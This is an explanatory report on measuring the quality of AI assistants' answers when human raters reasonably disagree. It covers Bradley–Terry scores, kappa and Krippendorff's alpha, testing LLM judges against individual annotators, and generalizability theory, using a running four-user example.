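# Measuring the quality of AI assistants' answers when users reasonably disagree

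## What is being measured, and how users can disagree without being wrong

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language, usually by running a large language model. Some requests have a known correct answer, so a machine can mark the reply. Most requests, such as summarising an article or advising on a gift, have no single correct answer, so developers and researchers ask people to judge the replies and turn the judgements into scores. They use the scores to rank models and to train them to give answers that people like.

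A rater is anyone who judges an answer, whether a user or a hired annotator. The rater responds to one or more questions about the answer, such as "is it accurate?". Each question is a criterion, known as an item in psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and attitudes. Researchers use criteria to measure a construct, which is a property such as helpfulness. Two raters can judge an assistant's answer differently without either making a mistake, whereas if two people marking a spelling test give the same word different marks, one of them is wrong.

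### Ratings, comparisons and scores

Raters judge answers in two ways. In a rating, the rater places one answer on a scale. Annotators for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset from NVIDIA, scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale and also scored its correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type any question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Its builders chose comparisons because they saw little hope of getting so many people to follow one grading rubric.

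A small invented example shows both forms. Four users put the same question to an assistant and rate three answers from 1 to 7.

| User | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Cleo | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Dev | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The usual way to turn ratings into a score is to average them. Here the two correct answers tie at 5, although all four users prefer one to the other. Ana and Ben rate the short answer two points higher, while Cleo and Dev rate the long one two points higher. The users also differ in how generously they rate, since Ben gives every answer one point more than Ana does, and Dev gives every answer one point less than Cleo does.

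Comparisons need a different calculation, because a vote only records who won. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo first proposed in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. It gives each competitor one number, its score, and ties the scores to the chance of winning:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score a − score b)))

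Suppose model a has a score of 1.5 and model b a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the probability that model a wins a comparison is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, and it should win about 73 comparisons in 100. If the scores were equal, the probability would be one half. In practice, the analyst starts with the votes and looks for the scores that make them most probable. With only two models and 73 wins to 27, the fitted difference is about 1.

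Only differences between scores have meaning, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A leaderboard therefore has to fix one model's score arbitrarily. Chatbot Arena set Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, at 1,114 points, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025). The site began with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and moved to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. Bradley–Terry is still in everyday use. *DSArena* (2026) uses a regularised version, which penalises extreme scores, to rank models that carry out data analyses.

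The four users show why such a penalty can help. If we treat the three answers as three models and each user's ratings as votes, the wrong answer loses all eight of its comparisons, and a fit without the penalty would push its score down without limit. The short and long answers split their votes two to two, so they get equal scores and each is predicted to beat the other half the time. Four people tossing coins would on average produce the same split, so the fitted scores can't show whether the users had different preferences or chose at random.

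Even when ratings aren't averaged across people, a tie is weak evidence of indifference because a five-point scale is coarse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected comparisons of the same pairs of answers that annotators had rated for *HelpSteer2*. The ratings and comparisons had a correlation of 0.90, but among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. However, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point to evidence that comparisons favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and recommend collecting both ratings and comparisons.

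### Rational disagreement

Two users disagree reasonably when they judge the same answer differently and each judgment is sound given that user's aims, knowledge, circumstances or reading of the question.

Users may have different aims. An executive and an engineer asking about the same system may need different amounts of detail. Users also differ in what they already know. *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of *HelpSteer2*, contrasts an explanation of gravity as things pulling on each other, which suits a beginner, with one about the curvature of spacetime, which suits an expert. Circumstances matter too. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Is coffee good for you?". A reply about antioxidants and alertness may serve most people well but be unacceptable to someone with high blood pressure. Finally, users can mean different things by the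 same question. "What is a transformer?" has at least two sensible readings, one electrical and one computational.

Questions that leave this much open are normal. Malaviya and colleagues had a language model label 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate assistants, allowing several labels per query. The model labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as missing essential information and 2% as ambiguous. Only 27% called for a specific, concise answer. When a query leaves so much open, a hired rater has to imagine who asked it, and two raters may imagine different people.

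To test how much of the disagreement comes from this guesswork, the same researchers added invented background to the queries, in the form of follow-up questions with answers ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes."), and had raters judge the same pairs of answers with and without it. With the background, the share of human judgements that matched the majority verdict rose by 3 to 5 percentage points in each of three model pairings, though none of the increases was statistically significant. Among LLM judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people, agreement rose by 8 to 11 points. The model they preferred also changed in all three pairings, though one was nearly tied without the background. For example, they favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without background, but favoured GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when it was included. Human preferences between those two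 models hardly changed. Missing context therefore accounts for some disagreement, but people who had the same context still went against the majority in about one judgement out of four.

Raters can also disagree because some of them make errors. Xu and colleagues count a label as an annotation error if the rater assigned it for an invalid reason, such as misreading the instructions, carelessness or difficulty with the interface. Training, clearer guidelines and better design reduce such errors, but training won't make a beginner need the expert's explanation. Factual mistakes are also errors, not differences in taste. For example, a rater might give the wrong answer in the table a 6 because they believe it.

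One way to distinguish errors from reasonable disagreements is to ask whether the rater would change their rating after learning the relevant facts. Someone who rated the wrong answer highly would withdraw the mark once they saw that it was false. Ana can learn that the long answer is accurate in every detail, and that Cleo finds it useful, and still reasonably prefer the short one. Xu and colleagues concede that separating the two kinds of disagreement in real data remains difficult. Some of the variation is also neither error nor taste, because people who repeat a judgement after a few days sometimes reach a different verdict. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters chose the same side only 68% of the time.

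Experts can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on specialists who rated the safety of assistants' answers about mental health. Their disagreements were principled because they came from different clinical philosophies, and averaging the ratings does not settle which philosophy is right.

### More of the same, or different amounts

Whether users can disagree without being wrong largely depends on which quality is being measured. Other things equal, nobody wants a less accurate answer, and all four users in the table put the wrong answer last. But users prefer different lengths, and an answer can be too short or too long for each of them. Preferences for warmth and caution vary in the same way. The same reply can seem considerate to one user and padded to another, and a warning that one user needs can feel like a lecture to someone else.

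*HelpSteer* kept the two sorts apart by having annotators rate correctness and coherence separately from complexity and verbosity. It then trained a model whose verbosity users can set, and raising that setting increased the average answer from 422 characters to 1,125. An assistant can therefore adjust length to suit each user, but there is no similar reason to make the number of mistakes adjustable.

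A single criterion such as "how helpful is this answer?" mixes the two sorts, and raters don't show how they combine them. The two sorts are also harder to separate than the examples suggest, because two people can agree that an answer contains a small mistake but disagree about how much it matters to them.

### What raters disagree about in practice

The best evidence on real disagreements about assistants' answers comes from *Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators from a pool of 189. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including high-disagreement cases that its makers had dropped, each rated by three to five of roughly 1,000 annotators in the United States. For HelpSteer2, the researchers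 inferred preferences from the difference between the two answers' ratings, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

The researchers called a pair diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. To check the scheme, three of the researchers labelled 50 more pairs per dataset, and they agreed moderately well. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

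| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
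| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In an underspecified example from HelpSteer2, the user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer described such a server in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that style or underspecification influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

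These figures are rough because the samples are small and the causes are the researchers' own judgments. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. Two of the refusal categories are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful replies, but absent from HelpSteer2. The main finding still holds, because error plays a part in no more than a quarter of the cases in either dataset. Even that share includes raters who noticed the same flaw but weighed it differently, so it overstates how often raters made mistakes.

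Dataset builders have often discarded such pairs. For their comparison data, Wang and colleagues took the three most similar judgements of each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3, and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, because they considered the true preference uncertain. If a two-point gap in the first table counts as a 2 on this scale, the judgements of the short and long answers are −2, −2, 2 and 2. The three closest span four points, so the pair would be dropped, even though Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev all have clear preferences. Zhang and colleagues would keep it as a case of significant preferences on both sides.

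### One standard, or each rater's own view

Whether disagreement among raters counts as a finding or a fault depends on what they were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two legitimate approaches. Under the descriptive paradigm, raters give their own views, and the result is treated as a survey of what people think. Under the prescriptive paradigm, they all apply one written standard, as a company enforcing a content policy needs them to. The paper argues against leaving the choice unmade, because the resulting labels neither record the range of raters' views nor reflect one view applied consistently.

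Their experiment used hate speech, not assistants' answers. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?". The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the second group's question with only a short definition. Average agreement was 74%, 94% and 73% respectively, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. An impersonal question was not enough to produce a common standard, and without detailed rules people seem to have fallen back on their own views.

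Each instruction has drawbacks. Guidelines take expertise to write, never cover every case, and require someone to decide whose view becomes the rule. However, readers can inspect that rule and dispute it. A survey of views needs raters who represent the population of interest. Röttger and colleagues put the number at dozens, if not hundreds, for each item, and few datasets have close to that many.

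Evaluations of assistants use both approaches. Chatbot Arena and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* record which answer the rater prefers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) relies more on guidelines, with checkboxes for incorrect information, missing information and unwarranted refusals. This is clearly better for judging correctness, because every rater should catch the same mistakes. But the same guidelines also say that a clear answer contains nothing irrelevant, redundant or repeated, so a rule about quality becomes partly a rule about length. If the four users had to follow a guideline favoring the briefest complete answer, Cleo and Dev would mark the short one higher. Agreement would rise, but both would still prefer the long answer when using the assistant themselves.

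Low agreement under descriptive instructions is equally hard to interpret, because it may come from real differences of view or from careless work. Röttger and colleagues warn that agreement statistics under such instructions can at best measure how subjective a task is, not how well the raters did it.

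## Agreement coefficients and what they leave out

Before turning ratings into a score, researchers usually check how far the raters agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of judgements that match. This percentage is hard to interpret on its own because raters answering at random would also match some of the time, and more often if one option were much more common than the others. An agreement coefficient corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

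### Kappa, weighted kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort the same answers into unordered categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Ana and Ben from the first table each call an answer "good" when they rated it 5 or higher, Ana calls only the short answer good and Ben calls both correct answers good, so they agree on two answers out of three. If they assigned their labels at random, with Ana using "good" once and Ben using it twice, both would say "good" with probability 1/3 × 2/3 and both would say "bad" with probability 2/3 × 1/3. Chance agreement is therefore 4/9, and kappa is (6/9 − 4/9)/(5/9) = 0.4. Kappa is modest even though Ana and Ben put the three answers in the same order with the same gaps between them. It is low only because Ben's ratings are one point higher and the cut-off for "good" falls between their ratings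 of the long answer.

On the original seven-point scale, Ana and Ben do even worse. They never give the same number, so their kappa is 0. Plain kappa is a poor choice here because it counts a 6 against a 7 as much as a 1 against a 7. Weighted kappa, which suits two raters using an ordered scale, makes larger gaps count for more, often by squaring them. The average squared gap between Ana's and Ben's ratings of the same answer is 1. If we pair each of Ana's ratings with every one of Ben's, regardless of answer, the average is 6.33. Their weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/6.33 = 0.84.

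In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used this squared version to measure agreement among three experts who judged replies to people's personal troubles in 200 conversations. Across 21 criteria, the median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58. Agreement was higher on criteria that concerned something visible in the text. Kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice a reply gave, but only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings.

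Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the three. It works with any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and suits categories, ordered scales or numbers, provided the analyst chooses a matching measure of distance between two ratings. The formula is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the pool, regardless of who gave them or which answers they rate. Kappa instead calculates the agreement expected by chance from each rater's own distribution of ratings.

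Researchers usually call an alpha of 0.80 or more good and one between 0.67 and 0.80 acceptable, and they avoid drawing conclusions from data with a lower alpha. These thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which trained coders apply a written codebook to texts such as news articles. Content analysts aim for inferences that other researchers can replicate, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) explain in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. A low alpha there suggests that the coders are not interchangeable, so another team might get different results.

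An alpha of 0.67 is not a sensible pass mark for users who report their own preferences, because they were never meant to be interchangeable. Nor does a high alpha prove that a measure is good. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a rule such as counting a keyword is trivially easy to replicate but usually a poor measure of the concept. A guideline that simply rewards brevity has the same weakness. Alpha can also be high when the rating scale works badly, a problem that item response models can detect.

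### The same raters, different answers

Alpha depends on which answers the raters saw as well as on how they judged them. The running example shows this with the interval version of alpha, which uses the squared difference between ratings as its distance.

The short answer received ratings of 6, 7, 4 and 3. These form six pairs, whose squared gaps of 1, 4, 9, 9, 16 and 1 average 6.67. The same calculation gives 1.33 for both the long answer and the wrong one. Observed disagreement is the average of these three figures, 3.11. Pooling all twelve ratings gives 66 pairs, with an average squared gap of 6.91. The next step is to repeat the calculation without the wrong answer.

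| Answers included | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.11 | 6.91 | 0.55 |
| The two correct ones | 4.00 | 3.43 | −0.17 |

Alpha falls from 0.55 to −0.17 although no rater has changed a rating. All four users gave the wrong answer a low rating, which widened the range of ratings and doubled the expected disagreement. The value of 0.55 mostly reflects that they can all tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Without the wrong answer, only their disagreement over length remains.

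A dataset builder can raise alpha by adding some obviously bad answers. Alpha will also tend to fall as assistants improve and bad answers become rarer, even if raters are as careful as before. An alpha of 0.5 on one dataset and 0.3 on another therefore doesn't show that the first group of raters did better work, unless answer quality varied about as much in both datasets.

Alpha also doesn't depend on who gave which rating. Suppose Ana and Cleo swapped their ratings of the long answer, so that Ana gave it 6 and Cleo gave it 4. Each of them would then rate the two correct answers equally, so two of the four preferences about length would disappear. Alpha would still be 0.55, because each answer would have the same four ratings as before. We therefore can't use alpha to tell whether the raters have stable tastes.

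### Rare categories

A similar effect appears with yes-or-no criteria when one of the two options is rare. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) studied how often assistants behave as if they were human, for example by claiming to have had a childhood. To check the labels from LLM judges, they had 37 people rate 924 exchanges between an assistant and a simulated user. Three people marked behaviours as present or absent in each exchange.

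The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from the first two. With two options, expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "present" ratings, so raw agreement and alpha together determine p.

| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Alpha | Implied share of "present" ratings | Implied chance that a second rater also says "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
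| Explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user | 95.57% | 0.101 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Claim to a personal history | 87.45% | 0.616 | 21% | 70% |
| Empathy | 55.57% | 0.111 | about 50% | about 55% |

Raters agreed most often about mentions of a relationship, yet this behaviour had the lowest alpha of the 13. Because they almost always marked it absent, two raters ticking boxes at random at the same rates would have agreed 95.07% of the time. The real raters agreed half a percentage point more often. Empathy has nearly the same alpha, but there the raters found the behaviour in about half the messages and disagreed about which ones.

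Ibrahim and colleagues correctly note that imbalanced data can produce a low alpha even when raw agreement seems high, but the low value is still meaningful. When one rater saw a mention of a relationship in a message, a second rater saw it only about one time in eight. Raw agreement of 95.57% can reassure a developer that most messages are free of such claims, but these ratings are little help in finding the messages that contain them. The same applies to other rare faults, such as dangerous medical advice, so a report of agreement should state how often raters used each option.

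### Three psychiatrists and four chatbots

Low agreement is harder to dismiss as carelessness when the raters are specialists rather than crowdworkers, which makes *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* an important test case. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales together and discussing practice cases. They then scored every answer independently, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria. These included correctness, empathy, severity of potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI system and advised professional help.

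Agreement was poor throughout. The pooled intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, was 0.269. For individual criteria, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Alpha was −0.203 for boundaries and no higher than 0.21 for any criterion.

The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical frameworks. In interviews after the ratings, Expert A put avoiding harm first, Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and Expert C emphasised cultural context. The best evidence comes from the ratings for boundaries, where Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and explained that a high mark required the assistant to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested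 professional help. Expert A's boundary ratings averaged 1.69 points higher than Expert C's.

This is convincing evidence that A and C applied different standards. It is less certain that clinical philosophy caused the difference, and some of the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks.

Alpha can be negative just because some raters score higher overall than others. The study's negative alpha therefore does not establish the researchers' interpretation, that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, neither prefers any answer to another, yet alpha is close to −1, because the two ratings of each answer always differ while half the pairs in the whole pool match. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was low but positive (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123), so on the whole the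 psychiatrists did not order the answers in opposite ways. The study also reports that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but this is very weak evidence of opposite preferences, because C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases.

A second argument rests on a misreading of the scale. Expert C gave the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries and the highest for severity and likelihood of harm. The researchers take high harm scores to mean more harm, and infer that C consistently saw the answers as more dangerous and less helpful. But in the raters' instructions, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. On that reading, C rated the answers safer than the other two raters did, while still wanting clearer disclaimers. C therefore wasn't simply a harsh marker, but the ratings don't show the single, consistent outlook the researchers describe.

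The disagreement may also come from the wording of the scale. For boundaries, a 2 describes an answer with no disclaimer that strays into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 describes one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits part of each description. C may have based the score on the missing disclaimer and A on the referral. If so, splitting the criterion in two might remove much of the disagreement without changing anyone's clinical philosophy. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among human coders, though those coders were classifying political texts. The psychiatrists' 90 minutes of preparation makes simple confusion less likely, but they could still have read the same line in two sensible ways.

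The design can't show whether the experts' frameworks explain their ratings, because each framework had only one representative. Expert B differs from Expert A in outlook, but also has 13 years of clinical experience instead of four and treats adults instead of children and adolescents. Any of these differences, or personal habit, could account for the ratings. The interviews took place after the ratings, and the researchers analysed them specifically to explain the patterns they had found. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, as the researchers acknowledge, so nobody knows how much each psychiatrist's ratings would have varied if repeated.

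Finally, the narrow range of answers may explain part of the low intraclass correlation. On the two harm criteria, the three psychiatrists' average marks were between 3.94 and 4.78 out of 5, so most answers seemed fairly safe to all of them. Adding some clearly dangerous answers would probably have raised the correlation, as the wrong answer raised alpha in the running example.

A better test would be to recruit several psychiatrists for each framework, ask them to state their framework before they see any answers, and have them rate some answers twice. If frameworks matter, psychiatrists who share one should agree with each other more than with the rest. The researchers recommend that experts declare their framework in advance. Until someone runs such a study, differing frameworks are a plausible explanation for the ratings on boundaries but only a guess for most of the other ratings.

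### Testing an LLM judge against individual people

Developers who want an LLM judge to do the rating commonly check it by combining several people's labels into a majority label and counting how often the judge matches it. When the two differ, the judge may be wrong, the people may be wrong, or both views may be defensible. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three people apply the same codebooks from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with each other most on the texts that also divided the people, a pattern that a single label per text hides.

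A misleading comparison can also make a judge look better than it is. Kumar and colleagues compared their LLM judge with the median of three experts' ratings, but compared individual experts with each other. The median of three ratings is usually steadier than any one of them, so it is easier to match. So the judge's median weighted kappa of 0.60, against 0.58 between experts, doesn't show that the judge was as good as an expert.

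Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, hold the judge and each human annotator to the same standard. Their test needs at least three annotators and roughly 50 to 100 answers that all of them have rated.

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana.
2. For each answer, measure how close the judge's rating is to those of the remaining annotators, and how close Ana's is.
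3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ana's minus an allowance for the cost of hiring people. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

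On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, which is one of the datasets closest to this report's subject because its experts compare conversations with two assistants.

The test works well when annotators are trying to apply the same standard. When their standards legitimately differ, it can reward a judge for averaging their ratings. In the running example, suppose a judge gives the three answers their average ratings of 5, 5 and 2. Whichever of the four users is left out, the judge comes at least as close to the other three as that user does, on every answer. The judge's record is perfect, though three answers are too few for the significance test. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge predicts the mean rating if closeness means squared error, and the majority vote if it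 means exact matches. In the example, the judge that predicts the mean rates the short and long answers equally, which none of the four users does.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that high disagreement makes the test harder to pass. They suggest treating failure as a sign of vague guidelines, unsuitable annotators or a subjective task, though it doesn't indicate which. Rare categories also cause problems. In one dataset of summaries, 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency were 5, so a judge that always answered 5 would pass. They correct for this by giving more weight to answers with less common labels. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to minority opinions or to particular annotators, which requires deciding whose opinion counts for more. They also call for separate methods to test whether a judge can represent a range of opinions.

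Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, assume that each rater's view may be valid. They recommend scoring a judge against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. Suppose 60% of users would call each answer in a set helpful, and a judge rates every answer helpful. Its average score against individual users would be 60%. It would score about 65% against the majority vote of three randomly chosen users, and close to 100% against that of a large enough panel, although 40% of users would still disagree with it on each answer. For questions with a true answer, such as whether an answer contains a false date, they advise checking the facts instead. They prove that when the facts are unavailable, no fixed panel size is guaranteed to give the right score.

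To make scores easier to interpret, they introduce rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgements predict another person's rating as well as the judge does. They calculated it for three earlier systems. A classifier that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 7.63 people. One that judged the credibility of news events was equivalent to 0.48, meaning that asking one person to rate 48% of the events would have been just as informative. The number depends on how well the people's votes are combined. Reddit's vote totals, used to predict which of two pictures someone would prefer, were equivalent to 2.39 people under the best method, but 11.41 under a cruder one that treated a single vote as nearly certain.

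Rater equivalence has a different limitation from alpha, which counts every difference in taste as disagreement to be reduced. Resnick and colleagues count every rating as a valid opinion, including one from a rater who clicked the wrong button. They also treat ratings as anonymous, independent draws from the range of opinions about an answer. Opinion is evenly split between the short and long answers, so collecting more anonymous votes won't help us predict which one the next user wants. But if Cleo has chosen longer answers all week, Cleo's next choice is easy to guess, and a method that ignores raters' identities can't use that history.

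Resnick and colleagues advise calculating rater equivalence separately for groups whose judgements may differ, such as liberals and conservatives in content moderation. This helps if the groups are known in advance and the raters represent them well. It would not help with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev unless the analyst already had a reason to group Ana with Ben and Cleo with Dev.

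## Separating harshness, taste and inconsistency

To find out why raters disagree, an analyst has to keep track of who gave each rating. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, does this by treating each rating as a sum of separate effects. A simple version for assistants' answers is

rating = overall mean + answer effect + rater effect + rater-by-answer interaction + occasion error

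The answer effect is how far above or below the average answer raters in general place a given answer. The rater effect is severity, one rater's tendency to score every answer lower than other raters do. The interaction is taste, which is how much more or less a rater likes an answer than the first two effects predict. Occasion error is inconsistency, the difference between the rating a rater gives an answer today and the one they usually give it.

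### Splitting the example into its parts

The mean of the whole table is 4. The short answer's average and Ben's average are both 5, each one point above the mean, so the predicted score is 6. Ben gave the short answer a 7, leaving +1. Cleo's average is 4, which predicts a 5 for the short answer, but Cleo gave it a 4, leaving −1. Across the table, Ana and Ben have leftovers of +1 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, Cleo and Dev have the reverse, and everyone has 0 for the wrong answer.

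The next step is to measure how much each part varies, starting with a "mean square" for each source.

1. The answers' averages of 5, 5 and 2 differ from the overall mean by 1, 1 and −2, and the squares add up to 6. Each average covers four ratings, which makes 24. Dividing by the number of answers minus one gives 12.
2. The raters' averages of 4, 5, 4 and 3 have squared deviations that add up to 2. Each covers three ratings, which makes 6, and dividing by the number of raters minus one gives 2.
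3. The eight leftovers of 1 or −1 have squares that add up to 8. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives 1.33.

The remainder alone would make the averages differ a little, even if all answers were equally good and all raters equally severe. The analyst therefore subtracts the remainder's mean square from those for answers and raters, then divides each result by the number of ratings in each average. Each answer's average covers four ratings and each rater's covers three, so the answer variance is (12 − 1.33)/4 = 2.67 and the rater variance is (2 − 1.33)/3 = 0.22.

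| Source | Mean square | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12 | 2.67 | 63% |
| Raters (severity) | 2 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Remainder (taste and inconsistency together) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 32% |

The intraclass correlation for a single rater is the answers' share of the total variance, 2.67/(2.67 + 0.22 + 1.33) = 0.63. It counts severity as error, which makes sense if a score of 5 has to mean the same thing whoever gave it. If the scores only have to rank the answers, and every rater has rated every answer, severity can be left out, and the single-rater figure is 2.67/(2.67 + 1.33) = 0.67. Kishore (2026), in the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, calls the first kind of reliability dependability and the second generalizability.

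Averaging several raters reduces the error variance but doesn't change the answer variance. With four raters, the relative reliability is 2.67/(2.67 + 1.33/4) = 0.89. This is very good by the usual standards, so averages from another four users of the same kind would probably rank the answers in much the same order. But the averages still don't show that the raters were split over the two correct answers.

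As with alpha, the reliability is high only because the wrong answer is included. Without that answer, the estimated answer variance is −0.67. A true variance can't be negative, but an estimate from so few ratings can be. Analysts treat a negative estimate as zero, which makes the reliability zero.

A bias that all the raters share becomes part of the answer effect, so it looks like quality. Kishore simulated scores in which LLM judges rewarded length more than human raters did. The judges' scores still had high generalizability and agreed well with the human scores. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the two sets of scores grew with the length of the text.

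### What a second round of ratings adds

Each user in the example rated each answer once, so the remainder of 1.33 combines taste with inconsistency. Ana's extra point for the short answer might reflect a lasting preference or a passing mood. To separate the two, the same people have to rate the same answers again. Recruiting a thousand more users wouldn't help if they also rated each answer only once.

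Suppose the four users rate the answers again a week later. They might give the same ratings, or they might all swap their ratings of the two correct answers, so that Ana now gives the short one a 4 and the long one a 6.

| Second round | Taste variance | Inconsistency variance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same ratings | 1.33 | 0 |
| Everyone swaps the two correct answers | 0 | 1.33 |

In the first case, no rating changes between rounds, so inconsistency is zero and the whole remainder is taste. In the second, Ana's two ratings of the short answer, 6 and 4, each lie one point from their average. The same is true of all four users and both correct answers, so the squared deviations add up to 16. Dividing by the twelve pairs of ratings gives 1.33. Averaged over both rounds, each user rates the two correct answers equally, so no sign of taste remains. (The estimate is again slightly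 negative and counts as zero.)

The first-round ratings are identical in both cases, so their alpha, intraclass correlation and averages are too. In the first case, a developer could please Ana by giving shorter answers, but in the second, her first ratings don't help predict what she will want next week.

Repeats separate stable judgements from unstable ones, but a stable judgement can still be an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two annotators who check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical expertise calls it true both times, and the other calls it false both times. The second annotator is consistent but wrong. In our model, this kind of error would add to the interaction and look like unusual taste.

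The analyst has to decide whether a question has one right answer for everybody before treating a stable difference between annotators as a mistake, because the numbers alone aren't enough to tell. Chew and colleagues therefore offer two versions of their model, one with a single true label for each item and one in which the true label may differ between annotators, along with a method for judging which suits a task better. The version with a single true label suits ratings of accuracy, but not ratings of length or warmth.

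### Shared and private taste in judging faces

Psychologists who study attractiveness have faced the same problem for longer, and Hönekopp's *Once More* (2006) is a good model for the design. Most researchers in the field had concluded that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, mainly because studies found a high Cronbach's alpha. This statistic measures how well the average ratings from one group of judges would match those from another group of the same size. It is different from Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters.

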